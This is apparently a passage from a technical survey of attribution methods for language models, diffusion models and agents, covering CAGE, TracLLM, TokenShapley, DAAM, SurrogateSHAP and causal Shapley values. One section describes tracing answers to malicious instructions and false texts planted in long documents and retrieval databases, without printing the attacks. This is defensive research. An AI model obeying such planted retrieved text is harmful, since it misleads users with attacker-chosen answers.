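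With invented numbers, suppose the last line of Ann's problem gets 0.1 of its credit directly from the sentence about the boxes, 0.3 from the sentence about giving pens away, and 0.6 from the line "3 × 4 = 12". That line in turn gets 0.9 from the boxes and 0.1 from the giving away. The totals are then

$$\text{boxes: } 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.64, \qquad \text{giving away: } 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.36.$$

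Direct scores alone would have ranked the giving away three times as high as the boxes.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on maths problems with four models and five underlying attribution methods. They removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the answer fell. CAGE did better than direct scores in all 40 comparisons, by 16% on average. However, CAGE sets negative scores to zero, which hides sentences that made the answer less likely. It also scales the scores, which hides how strong the influence was. Even if the model would have written a sentence after almost any prompt, CAGE still passes all of that sentence's credit back to the given prompt.

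*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, which scores each reasoning step for its effect on every later one. It removes one sentence or step at a time, leaves the rest of the text unchanged, and measures how the average log-probability of each later step changes. This takes only about one run of the model per step. In removal tests on four reasoning models and five datasets, its scores did better than those of earlier methods. But the scores do not include influence that passes through other steps. For example, if AttriCoT removes "3 × 4 = 12" and leaves "12 − 5 =" in place, the model can still easily predict the 7, so the removed step gets little credit for it.

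### Passages as players

Shapley values for every token of a long document would take far too many evaluations. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, therefore use whole passages as players. Their aim is to find the passages that led a model to a particular output, such as a false answer planted by an attacker. The value of a coalition is the probability of the original output when the model sees only the passages in it:

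$$v(S) = p(\text{original output} \mid \text{instruction}, S).$$

There are two simpler ways to score a passage. One shows the model only that passage, and the other, called leave-one-out, removes it from the full context. Each fails in a different situation. If one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, the model needs both to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie. If two passages each give the release date of a series, either one is enough. With idealized probabilities of 0 and 1, each passage gets these scores:

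| Situation | Passage alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both passages needed | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Either passage enough | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

To save time, TracLLM starts with a few large groups of passages and scores each group. It keeps the $K$ best groups, splits each in half and repeats this until each group contains a single passage. TracLLM also averages only the largest 20% of a group's marginal contributions, because a passage may help only when another is already present. The resulting scores can rank passages, but they are no longer Shapley values and do not add up to the change in probability. In the example with Alice, each passage contributes 0 in one order and 1 in the other. Keeping only the larger contribution gives both passages a score of 1, and the total of 2 is twice the change in probability.

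Wang and colleagues planted malicious texts in two kinds of context. In the MuSiQue test they inserted an instruction five times into a long document, and in the HotpotQA test they added false texts to a database from which the system retrieved 50 texts per question. Precision is the share of reported passages that really were malicious:

| Method | MuSiQue precision | Time | HotpotQA precision | Time |
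|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 s | 0.80 | 135 s |
| Passage alone | 0.94 | 4 s | 0.77 | 2 s |
| Shapley values from sampled orders | 0.68 | 456 s | 0.75 | 146 s |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 s | 0.27 | 27 s |

Scoring each passage alone was almost as accurate as TracLLM and took a small fraction of the time, because one malicious text was usually enough to produce the false answer. This also explains why leave-one-out did badly, since removing one malicious text left the others in place. TracLLM's extra computation should be more worthwhile when an answer combines several passages, which these attacks rarely required. The later *AttnTrace* (2025) uses the model's attention weights and reports better results than existing methods.

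Defining the coalition value differently can turn a source's high score into a negative one. *MaxShapley* (2025) describes a game in which the model writes a new answer from each subset of sources and a second model grades its quality. A malicious passage would get a high score in TracLLM, because it makes the original false answer more likely, but probably a negative one in this game, because it makes the answer worse. TracLLM's score helps to find the cause of an error, while MaxShapley's helps to decide which sources deserve credit. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) explains each token of the answer separately, with the retrieved documents as players. It points out that documents retrieved for the same question often overlap, so treating them as independent is unrealistic.

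### Matching single words to their sources

Passages are too coarse for tracing a single number or name in an answer to its source. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the tokens of the context as players and avoids running the language model on every coalition. It stores each context token with an embedding of the words before it. To explain a token of the answer, it looks for stored tokens whose preceding words resemble those before the answer token. These nearest neighbours vote on the next token. A coalition has value 1 if the vote gives the token that the model wrote, and 0 otherwise. This game is simple enough that its Shapley values can be computed exactly.

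In the experiments, only the nearest neighbour determines the predicted token. Suppose the answer contains "1998", and the context has two similar phrases, one followed by "1998" and one by "2004". If the phrase before "1998" is the closer match, "1998" gets a score of 1 and "2004" gets 0. If the other phrase is closer, "1998" gets 1/2 and "2004" gets −1/2, because the prediction is "2004" instead of the correct token whenever both are present.

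These values are exact for the vote but not for the language model. If the model had learned the year in training and didn't use the context, "1998" would still get the same score. The method also gives positive scores only to tokens that exactly match the answer token, so "3" and "4" can't get positive scores for an answer of "12".

On a dataset in which people had marked the passage supporting each key word, TokenShapley found the right passage for 92.5% of the examples with Llama-3, while a method that compares the model's internal representations found it for 83.9%. These labels show which passage supports a word, but not whether the model used it. A test on news summaries came closer to measuring what the model used, by removing the highest-scoring sentences and checking how far the log-probability of the summary fell. It fell by 1.01 for TokenShapley and by 1.38 for ContextCite, which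 fits a linear formula to the effects of removing sentences. ContextCite has an advantage here because its formula is fitted to the quantity the test measures.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) directly tests whether a statement came from the retrieved text or from the model's own knowledge. On its accuracy measure, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed token with and without the retrieved text scored 0.79, while methods that score whole passages, including leave-one-out, scored between 0.59 and 0.67. Explaining the disputed token itself therefore seems to help, even with a very simple comparison.

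### Text without a left-to-right order

Some diffusion language models start with a row of mask tokens, which stand for unknown words, and replace them with real tokens over many denoising steps. They can fill in the end of a sentence before the beginning, so there is no next token to explain. For the prompt "The capital of France is", Nguyen distinguishes three questions: what explains a half-finished text at a given step, which denoising step fixed "Paris" as the answer, and which prompt words explain the final answer. For the second question, the players are the denoising steps, so testing a step requires altering it and rerunning the steps that follow.

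Mask tokens also provide a natural reference input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) starts Integrated Gradients from the mask token's embedding, because the model learns during training to treat it as missing information. Autoregressive models have no such token, and the all-zero vectors that Nguyen used for OLMoE are unlike anything these models process in training. On Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model from Guide Labs, where Nguyen works, the completeness residual fell from 26% to 18% when the number of points on the path rose from 128 to 256. Steerling-8B differs from OLMoE in too many ways to attribute this decrease to the diffusion process alone.

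Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, compute a separate attribution for each denoising step. At step $t$, the explained quantity is the total log-probability of the tokens that the model has filled in so far:

$$F_t = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{filled in}} \log p_t(y_i).$$

When the number of filled-in tokens grows during generation, they use an average instead of a sum. For the reference, they mask the prompt and keep the generated tokens fixed. The attributions then add up to the difference that the prompt makes to $F_t$.

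Their method, DLIG, applies Integrated Gradients to the activations of a chosen layer instead of the input embeddings, which shows how the attribution changes with depth as well as over time. But the layers mix information between positions, so in a deeper layer, part of the prompt's influence has already moved to the positions of the generated tokens. The scores at the prompt's positions therefore may not add up to the prompt's full effect.

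Aswal and Hudelot used DLIG to check three hypotheses about DiffuGPT-M, a model with 355 million parameters. The first task was to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The model answered "yes" too often, getting 91% of the same-meaning pairs right but only 36% of the others. One possible reason was that "yes" and "no" answers draw on the prompt at different depths. The attributions did not support this, as their average depth was about layer 7 for both answers.

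In the second task, the model had to follow a chain of facts mixed with irrelevant ones. The share of positive attribution on the right chain was 15 percentage points above chance when the model answered correctly and 14 points above chance when it chose the wrong option. The errors therefore do not seem to come from attention to irrelevant facts. This comparison leaves out 145 of the 500 answers, which named the wrong subject or an option that was not on offer. Aswal and Hudelot did not confirm the result by changing the model's activations, and they describe their attributions as hypotheses to be tested this way.

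In the third task, the model filled in the missing middle sentence of 1,000 five-sentence stories. Unlike an autoregressive model, it can use the sentences after the gap, and these received only slightly less attribution than the sentences before it. Aswal and Hudelot compared the total attribution on the surrounding sentences with how closely the new sentence matched the original. They found no correlation at the first denoising steps and a growing one later. The relationship must be weak, because the total did not reliably distinguish the better half of the stories from the worse half at any step.

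The result also depended on which sentence was explained. When Aswal and Hudelot explained the probability of the original sentence instead of the model's own sentence, the correlation was clearly positive from the first step, at about 0.2. The original's attributions may be higher simply because it is close to what the model is generating, so they suggest that the correlation has little to do with how much the model uses the context.

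## Explaining generated images

An image generator outputs a picture rather than a class score. To compute an attribution, researchers must therefore choose a number that represents the picture or some aspect of how the model made it, and this choice determines what the attribution explains. They have used a latent variable of an autoencoder, a classification of the picture as real or fake, the similarity between the picture and the prompt, and the quality of everything a model generates.

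### Grad-CAM for variational autoencoders

*Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) applies Grad-CAM to a VAE's encoder, which compresses an image into a latent vector $z$. To explain one element $z_i$, the method runs an image through the encoder and follows the steps of Grad-CAM, with $z_i$ in place of the class score and the encoder's last activation maps in place of the classifier's. A latent vector with 32 elements gives 32 heat maps, which one can average into a single map.

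The ReLU causes a problem here because the sign of a latent variable is arbitrary, whereas a higher "dog" score in a classifier always favours "dog". Flipping the sign of $z_i$ in the encoder and adjusting the decoder to match would leave the generated images unchanged, but the heat map would show the regions that lowered the original $z_i$, which were dark before.

Liu and colleagues used their maps to find defects. They trained a VAE only on normal images, expecting an abnormal image to get unusual latent values. Their maps explained the sum of the elements of the mean latent vector. When they trained the VAE on the digit 1 and gave it a 7, the map highlighted the 7's horizontal bar.

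For a quantitative test they used MVTec-AD, a set of 5,354 photographs of objects and textures in which the defects are marked pixel by pixel. The measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen defective pixel is brighter on the map than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 0.5. The maps did better than four earlier methods on most kinds of object, but not on all, as these examples show:

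| Category | Best earlier method | VAE map |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Hazelnut | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Capsule | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Tile | 0.93 | 0.80 |

A high score on this measure doesn't guarantee an accurate outline. For cables, the best overlap between the highlighted region and the marked defect was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The sum is also an odd measure of abnormality. If two latent variables are normally near 0 and a defect changes them to 3 and −3, their sum is still 0. The gradient of the sum also gives every variable the same weight, however unusual the variable's value is. A sum of squares would weight each variable by its distance from 0. Liu and colleagues also describe an alternative that compares the latent values with those of normal images.

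They then trained the VAE with a penalty for overlap between the maps of different latent variables, because a VAE is easier to interpret if each variable captures a single property, such as shape or position. A standard score for this separation rose from about 0.82 to 0.90. After such training, though, separate maps are no longer good evidence that the variables have separate meanings, because the penalty itself pushes the maps apart.

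### Concept scores and medical attributes

A single latent variable often has no simple meaning. Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, therefore explain a direction in latent space that stands for a concept such as "smiling". They encode images with and without the concept and subtract the two averages to get a concept vector $z_c$. The concept score of an image is the dot product of its latent vector with $z_c$:

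$$z_c = \frac{1}{n^+}\sum_{\text{with}} z \;-\; \frac{1}{n^-}\sum_{\text{without}} z, \qquad S_{\text{concept}} = z_c \cdot z.$$

For example, if smiling faces average (2, 1) and other faces average (0, 1), the concept vector is (2, 0). A face at (1.5, 3) then has a score of 3, which depends only on its first latent variable. The gradient of this score with respect to the pixels gives the heat map.

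On photographs of celebrities, the maps for hats and eyebrows were as expected. For smiles, one way of computing gradients highlighted the mouth and chin, and another highlighted the teeth and cheeks, although the concept score was the same.

Brocki and Chung also pasted coloured squares into some of the training images and used "has a square" as the concept. The map highlighted blue squares but not black ones, even though the concept score clearly separated images with and without a black square. The score therefore contained the right information, but the gradient method failed to trace it back to the dark pixels.

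A concept score also reflects whatever else the example images have in common. If nearly everyone wearing lipstick in the photographs also wears eye makeup, the vector for "lipstick" will include both, and its map may highlight the eyes.

In *Attri-VAE*, Cetin, Stephens and colleagues (2022) choose the meaning of a latent variable before training, so they don't have to search for a direction. They work with heart MRI scans and add a training term that makes the variable rise with a measured attribute, such as the volume of a region. A heat map of that variable, computed with Liu and colleagues' method, then shows which parts of the scan affect the encoded volume.

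### Why these maps do not explain generation

All of these maps explain how the encoder processes an existing image. To generate a new image, a VAE draws a random latent vector and runs only the decoder, so there is no input image to overlay with a heat map.

The encoder and decoder can also differ in which image regions matter. An encoder might infer a smile mainly from the cheeks, while increasing the smile concept in the latent vector might make the decoder redraw the mouth and eyes. Changing the latent vector and decoding it shows which regions the decoder redraws. Cetin and colleagues change the latent variable for one attribute, and Brocki and Chung add the smile vector to the latent vector of a face.

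One could also use Shapley values to explain the decoder, treating the latent variables as players and attributing a measured property of the decoded image to them. A standard VAE samples these variables independently when it generates images, so on-manifold and off-manifold removal would give the same result. The main remaining choice would be which property to measure.

### Judging a picture and making it

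In a GAN, the discriminator is a classifier with two classes, real and generated, so Grad-CAM works on it without changes. The resulting map shows which regions led the discriminator to classify the image as real or generated, but not how the generator produced those regions. If two generators produced the same image, the discriminator's map would be the same for both.

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025) mention two other uses of explanations with GANs in *Refining Visual Artifacts in Diffusion Models via Explainable AI-based Flaw Activation Maps*. David Bau and colleagues studied the generator more directly by analysing what individual neurons represent. Nagisetty and colleagues used explanations to identify important regions and included these in the generator's training updates. This is possible because a generator learns from the discriminator's gradients, so changing each region's weight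 changes what the generator learns.

Lee and colleagues do something similar for diffusion models, which have no discriminator. They train a separate VGG-16 classifier to distinguish real from generated images and apply Grad-CAM to its "fake" class to produce what they call flaw activation maps. In the second phase of training, they add the average map of a batch of images to the noise that the diffusion model has to remove, and strengthen the model's attention in the regions the map highlights. The finished model generates images without any maps.

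They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images; lower is better. FID fell from 27.0 to 19.7 (27.3%) on photographs of flowers and from 9.42 to 9.09 (3.4%) on churches. These results show that the training method helped, but not that the maps mark real flaws. Averaging the maps over a batch removes the flaws of individual images and leaves the places where the classifier usually finds evidence of a fake. Training with the same maps moved to random positions would show how much the positions matter.

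### Which word of the prompt

Text-to-image diffusion models contain a link between words and regions that is easy to turn into a heat map. In Stable Diffusion, the denoising network works on a compressed version of the picture, laid out as a grid, and uses the prompt through cross-attention layers. At denoising step $t$, such a layer computes a query vector for every cell and a key vector for every token, collected in the matrices $Q$ and $K$. With $d$ as the length of these vectors, the attention weights are

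$$A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

The token weights in each cell add up to 1. The cell receives the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, which carry their content.

In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) collect one word's attention weights from all cells into a map and enlarge it to the size of the picture. They combine these maps over all layers, attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) and denoising steps. They tested whether the resulting DAAM map covered the right object for nouns, and asked people to rate the maps for all parts of speech.

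The maps also helped them study errors in the pictures. They found that the maps for adjectives cover too much of the picture, so the map for "red" in "a red car" might also cover the street. Prompts with two nouns from the same category, such as "zebra" and "giraffe", produced worse pictures.

Unlike Grad-CAM and SHAP, DAAM has no explained quantity. An attention weight is the factor that multiplies a word's value vector in the mixture, and it doesn't measure how much the picture would change without the word. Suppose that in some cell "Mars" has a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1, while "horse" has a weight of 0.4 and a value vector of length 1. "Mars" is brighter on the map, but it adds a vector of length 0.06 to the cell, compared with 0.4 for "horse". The text encoder also mixes information between the words before the attention layers use them, so the vector for "horse"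 may carry part of the meaning of "riding".

Combining all attention maps into one can also hide differences between attention heads. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) addresses this by selecting the heads that respond most to the target concept.

Changing a word is a more direct way to find out what it does. *Diffusion Explainer* (2023), an interactive teaching tool, lets users compare the pictures from two versions of a prompt. If both start from the same noise, the differences come from the change in wording. But changing one word can rearrange the whole picture, so the comparison may not show which region corresponded to the word.

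### Classifier methods adapted to diffusion models

DF-RISE and DF-CAM adapt two classifier methods to diffusion models. The first is based on RISE, one of the methods that Huber and colleagues compared on Atari agents. As *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) explains, RISE covers an image $x$ with many random masks $M_m$ and adds the masks up, each weighted by the class probability $f^c$ of the masked image:

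$$S \propto \sum_m f^c(x \odot M_m)\,M_m.$$

A region becomes bright if the class probability tends to be high when that region is visible. DF-CAM adapts class activation maps.

Diffusion models don't output a class score, so explanation methods adapted to them need another number to weight the masks or activation maps. The adaptation must also specify the denoising steps at which to apply the masks or record the activations. Maps from early and late steps can therefore differ without either being wrong.

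In his master's thesis at Addis Ababa University, *Attribution Methods for Explainability of Predictive and Deep Generative Diffusion Models*, Yadeta (2025) presents DiffuSAGE, a hybrid that scores words, denoising steps and regions. The explained quantity $F$ is the similarity between the prompt and the picture, which he measures with CLIP, a model that represents texts and pictures as vectors in the same space.

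The method combines Integrated Gradients, Aumann-Shapley values and cross-attention. Aumann-Shapley values extend Shapley values to inputs that can be partly present. For the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, their formula is the same as that of Integrated Gradients with a reference input of zero, so combining the two adds nothing in that case.

The pseudocode in the thesis doesn't follow this formula. It computes the ordinary gradient at every denoising step and adds the gradients up with weights $w_t$:

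$$\phi_i = \sum_t w_t\,\frac{\partial F(z_t)}{\partial E_i},$$

where $E_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $z_t$ is the partly denoised picture. These gradients don't follow a path from a reference input, so they don't have completeness. Yadeta rescales the scores to add up to 1 and says that this satisfies the efficiency axiom. But efficiency requires them to add up to the actual change in similarity, and almost any set of numbers can be rescaled to add up to 1.

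To make a word's heat map, the pseudocode multiplies the word's cross-attention weights by the size of the gradient of $F$ in each cell. That gradient is the same for every word, so it can brighten or darken a region on all the maps, but any difference between the maps for "astronaut" and "horse" comes from cross-attention, as in DAAM.

For the prompt "an astronaut riding a horse on Mars", "astronaut" and "Mars" got the highest scores, and "an", "a" and "on" got almost none. Yadeta takes the low scores as a sign that the method filters out uninformative words. However, he also writes that the method removes such words from the prompt at the start, which alone could explain the low scores.

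The thesis compares DiffuSAGE with three other methods by adding or deleting the highest-scoring words first:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.702 | 0.635 |
| DF-RISE | 0.730 | 0.615 |
| DF-CAM | 0.693 | 0.604 |
| DiffuSAGE | 0.820 | 0.550 |

Yadeta reports an insertion score 12.4% higher than DF-RISE's and a deletion score 9.1% lower. The deletion score is in fact 10.5% lower than DF-RISE's, and the 9.1% figure roughly fits the comparison with DF-CAM. These results come from a single thesis, and its formulas and pseudocode differ, so it is hard to tell which version of the method produced them.

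### Which denoising step

Yadeta also measures the importance of a step by stopping the process there, decoding the unfinished picture and calculating how far its similarity to the prompt falls short of the final value. This measure favours early steps, because the shortfall shrinks with each step if similarity rises throughout. Suppose the similarity is 0.10, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.30 after four successive steps. The shortfalls are 0.20, 0.10, 0.02 and 0, so the first step looks the most important, although the second step raised the similarity as much as the third and fourth together.

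The increase at each step would be a better measure, but it still shows only when CLIP can detect something in the image, not when the model determines that it will appear. In Yadeta's example "a man drinking coffee", a vague human outline had appeared by step 10 and the posture was clear by step 30. The cup became more prominent between steps 40 and 60, but the model may have determined long before then that the image would include one.

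Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a model to answer questions in ordinary language about a diffusion model's activations. This model could describe the content of the final picture from activations at early denoising steps, which is evidence that those steps contain more information than is visible in the unfinished picture. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this early stage, when the picture is still mostly noise, as particularly poorly understood.

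Making a separate attention map for each step avoids DAAM's averaging over time. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a tool that follows each word's attention from step to step and shows where two words compete for the same part of the image. The tool can show when the map for "horse" settles in one place, but not whether the horse could still become something else.

One could test that by changing "horse" to "camel" from a certain step onwards and letting the process finish. If the picture still shows a horse, the earlier steps had already fixed the animal. Repeating this with different switching points and many starting noises would show when the choice usually becomes final.

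### Which training data

When the question is where the model learned to draw a horse, the players are the training images or the people who supplied them. Attributing the generated image to prompt words or denoising steps doesn't answer that question.

In *SurrogateSHAP*, Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026) treat each contributor of data as a player, for example an artist, a brand or a hospital. The value of a coalition $S$ is a property of the pictures from a model trained only on that coalition's data:

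$$v(S) = \mathcal{F}(p_{\theta_S}).$$

Here $p_{\theta_S}$ is the distribution of the pictures that this model generates, and $\mathcal{F}$ could be their average aesthetic score or their FID. Calculating the Shapley values exactly would require training a model for every coalition. On a set of small photographs with 20 contributors, training and evaluating each model took almost four hours.

Lu and colleagues avoid retraining by using the full model and changing only the prompts. For a coalition of three painters, they generate pictures from prompts that each name one of the three and evaluate the results. This took about 11 minutes per coalition instead of four hours. They then train a set of decision trees to predict the value of any coalition and calculate the trees' Shapley values exactly with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models.

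This shortcut assumes that leaving out other contributors' data would hardly change the pictures for the remaining prompts. If Van Gogh's paintings also helped the model imitate Gauguin, Van Gogh gets no credit for that help, because the full model has already learned from both.

Lu and colleagues tested the scores by training models on new coalitions of contributors. They ranked the coalitions by the models' results and compared this with the ranking predicted by adding up the contributors' scores. For FID on the small photographs, the rank correlation was 0.51, compared with 0.35 for leave-one-out. For the aesthetic score on works by 258 post-impressionist artists, it was 0.39 in the paper's table, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. The scores predict the rankings better than the alternatives but leave much of the variation between coalitions unexplained.

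A medical example provides stronger evidence because it tests the attribution by retraining the model. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on skin images from ten hospitals. They ran two classifiers on the generated images, one for the patient's sex and one for melanoma, and found a correlation of 0.21 between their outputs. When they used this correlation as the coalition value, Hospital 7 had the highest score. Its images often showed dark hair, which is linked with both male patients and the dark colouring of melanoma. When they retrained the model without Hospital 7's data, the correlation fell to 0.0005, which supports the attribution.

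SurrogateSHAP explains a property of many pictures. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, instead look for training images related to one aspect of a single picture, such as its style. At each denoising step, they run the network twice on the same noisy picture, once with the actual condition $y_c$ and once with a reference condition that changes only that aspect. The difference between the internal activations $H$ is the response:

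$$R(x_t) = H(x_t, t, y_c) - H(x_t, t, y_{\text{ref}}).$$

A response trajectory records the strength and direction of this difference over many steps. The method computes trajectories for the generated image and for noisy versions of the training images, then ranks the training images by how well their trajectories match that of the generated image.

In one experiment, a model trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles was asked to generate a red triangle. The best-matching training image had the right shape in 91.2% of cases when the query was about shape, and the right colour in 90.8% when it was about colour. With D-TRAK, an earlier method, the top-ranked image almost always had the right colour but always had the wrong shape.

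The results for paintings in five styles were uneven. When a picture combined a style with an object, the best match had the right style in 90% of cases but the right object in only 30%. The four other methods in the comparison never ranked a training image with the right object first.

These percentages measure how often the retrieved images have the right property, not whether the generated picture depended on them. A picture of a horse may respond to the condition in the same way as thousands of training images, and removing any one of them might change nothing. Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for the effect of removing a training image from their comparison, but note that this differs from deleting the image and retraining the model.

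### One picture, several answers

Suppose a diffusion model draws a picture for "an astronaut riding a horse on Mars". The astronaut sits on a brown horse, one of the horse's hooves is deformed, and there is a flag in the background that the prompt didn't mention. The methods would give these kinds of answers:

| Method | What it returns | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on a VAE | Regions that affect a latent variable when the encoder processes the finished picture | How the model made the picture |
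| Flaw activation map | Regions that look generated, perhaps the hoof | Why the model drew the hoof that way |
| DAAM | A map for each word | What would change without the word |
| DiffuSAGE | Scores for words and steps, and a map for each word | Anything that barely affects CLIP similarity |
| SurrogateSHAP | Contributors' shares in a property of many pictures | This particular picture |
| Response trajectories | Training images with a similar response to "horse" | Whether the picture depended on them |

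None of these answers explains the composition well. "Riding" describes how the astronaut and the horse are arranged, and a bright region can't show that. Tang and colleagues examined how the maps of grammatically linked words interact, but an overlap between "riding" and "horse" doesn't show why the astronaut is on top. One test is to run the prompt "a horse riding an astronaut" with the same starting noise. If the astronaut is still on top, the model did not use the word order, which the maps of the first picture could not have shown.

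The flag is even harder to explain because no word in the prompt refers to it. The attention weights in each of its cells must still add up to 1, so DAAM will assign those cells to some of the words, perhaps "astronaut". This doesn't show that the word caused the flag, which may have come from the starting noise instead. None of these methods scores the noise.

Explaining the flag requires a number that is about the flag, such as the share of pictures in which a detector finds one, measured over many starting noises. The words can then be the players. Suppose the shares are 1% with neither "astronaut" nor "Mars" in the prompt, 5% with only "astronaut", 3% with only "Mars", and 31% with both. The Shapley values, in percentage points, are

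$$\text{astronaut: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(5-1)+(31-3)\big] = 16, \qquad \text{Mars: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(3-1)+(31-5)\big] = 14.$$

The two words' contributions add up to the full increase of 30 points, most of which appears only when both words are present. The model might have learned to add flags from photographs of the Moon landings. Removing those photographs from the training data and retraining the model could test this. Even with both words, 69% of the pictures have no flag, so whether one appears in a particular picture also depends on the starting noise.

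## Leaving inputs out, and what it costs

The flag calculation compared prompts with and without "astronaut" and "Mars", without specifying the wording of the shorter prompts. Removing "astronaut" could leave "an riding a horse on Mars" or "a person riding a horse on Mars", and the two might be flagged at different rates. Choosing how to leave out an input is harder for agents, whose states depend on their own policy, and for texts, where each word depends grammatically on its neighbours.

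### States an agent never meets

The vehicle that follows road signs encounters only two signs, equally often: a right arrow with 10 miles and a left arrow with 2 miles. Off-manifold removal can also create a sign that combines the right arrow with 2 miles. The vehicle's network still returns an action for this sign, although nothing in its training favored any particular action.

Suppose one network reads only the arrow, and another turns right at 10 miles and left at 2 miles. On the route, they behave identically. At the first junction, each turns right with probability 1 when it knows both features and 0.5 when it knows neither. The rest depends on the kind of removal:

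| Removal | Network reads | Only direction known | Only distance known | Score of direction | Score of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-manifold | Either | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Off-manifold | Arrow | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Off-manifold | Distance | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Off-manifold removal shows which feature each network uses, which on-manifold removal can't do because it only uses states where the two networks give the same output. But the off-manifold scores are clear only because both networks apply a simple rule to impossible signs. Beechey and colleagues prefer on-manifold removal because a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. They add that neural networks usually use all their inputs to some degree, so guaranteeing that unused features score zero has little benefit.

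They also considered two other ways to remove features. The first is to train a new agent on only some of the features, but that agent would solve a different problem and might behave nothing like the original. The second is to give the original agent a special value meaning "unknown", but an agent that never received this value in training would not have learned to treat it as missing information.

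On-manifold scores depend on how often the agent visits each state, which can change even if the policy doesn't. If half of all trips started at the second junction, only a third of the vehicle's junction visits would be to the first junction. With neither feature known, the probability of turning right would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, and each feature's score at the first junction would rise from 0.25 to 0.33.

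### Which features cause which

Causal Shapley values use knowledge of how the features influence each other. Their coalition value is

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_C = x_C)\right],$$

where $do$ means that someone sets the known features to their values instead of merely observing them. Setting a feature changes the features it influences but not the ones that influence it.

In the earlier example, the model returns its first feature and ignores the second, and the features are either both 0 or both 1. If the first feature causes the second, setting the second to 1 does not affect the first, so the first gets 0.5 and the second gets 0, as with off-manifold removal. If the second causes the first, setting either one to 1 makes the output 1, so each gets 0.25, as with on-manifold removal.

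Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, compared causal Shapley values with Kernel SHAP, which used off-manifold removal. Their agent controls a robot arm that moves a lever to a target angle. It observes three joint angles, the gripper's opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It outputs movements for three joints and a command to open or close the gripper. Remman and colleagues explained the agent's actions at three moments from runs on the real robot, in which the arm pushed, grasped and pulled the lever.

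The causal method needs an ordering of the features. The ordering starts with the target angle, followed by the joint angles, the gripper opening and the two distances, then the lever's current angle. Because the joint angles determine where the gripper is, the causal method generally assigned them more credit than Kernel SHAP did, while Kernel SHAP assigned more to the distances. At the moment the gripper pulled the lever, the distances accounted for over half of Kernel SHAP's total absolute score for three of the four commands.

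Remman and colleagues consider large scores for the joint angles reasonable, since a joint is difficult to control without knowing its position. But this is a judgement about which features the agent should use, and they did not test which ones it used. At the moment of grasping, the causal method gave the lever's current angle the lowest score overall, which they call curious because the arm needs the lever's position. They suspect that the method assigned the credit to features earlier in the ordering.

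The ordering also contained links they knew to be false. Their software could not represent a feature without causal connections, so they had to place the target angle before features it doesn't influence. The ordering also treated the joint angles as causes of the gripper's opening. Both methods gave the target angle similar scores for all commands, which suggests that misplacing it did little harm.

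### Ways to remove a word

Deleting a word can do more than remove one piece of information from a sentence. Suppose a model rates the sentiment of "The film was not bad". Deleting "film" leaves "The was not bad", so the change in the rating partly reflects the broken grammar. Deleting "not" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning.

There are several alternatives to deletion:

| Method | What "absent" means | Side effect |
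|---|---|---|
| Delete the token | It was never written | Later tokens move up, and the grammar or meaning can change |
| Mask its attention | Other tokens cannot read it | A gap remains in the positions |
| Set its embedding to zero | Its position holds an empty vector | The model may never have met such a vector |
| Substitute plausible words | The word is unknown | The substitutes add content of their own |
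| Drop the whole prompt | The model has no prompt at all | There is only one total for all the words |

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) points out that deleting tokens changes the positions of the other tokens, whereas masking attention does not. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many implementations keep the length stable by replacing tokens instead of deleting them.

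Zero embeddings also preserve the input's length, and a comparison with other zeroed tokens can account for the model's unfamiliarity with them. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains language models' uncertainty about multiple-choice answers, sets the highest-scoring token's embedding to zero and measures the change in uncertainty, then repeats this with randomly chosen tokens. Both measurements should include the general effect of a zero vector, so the difference between them is more informative about the token than the first measurement alone.

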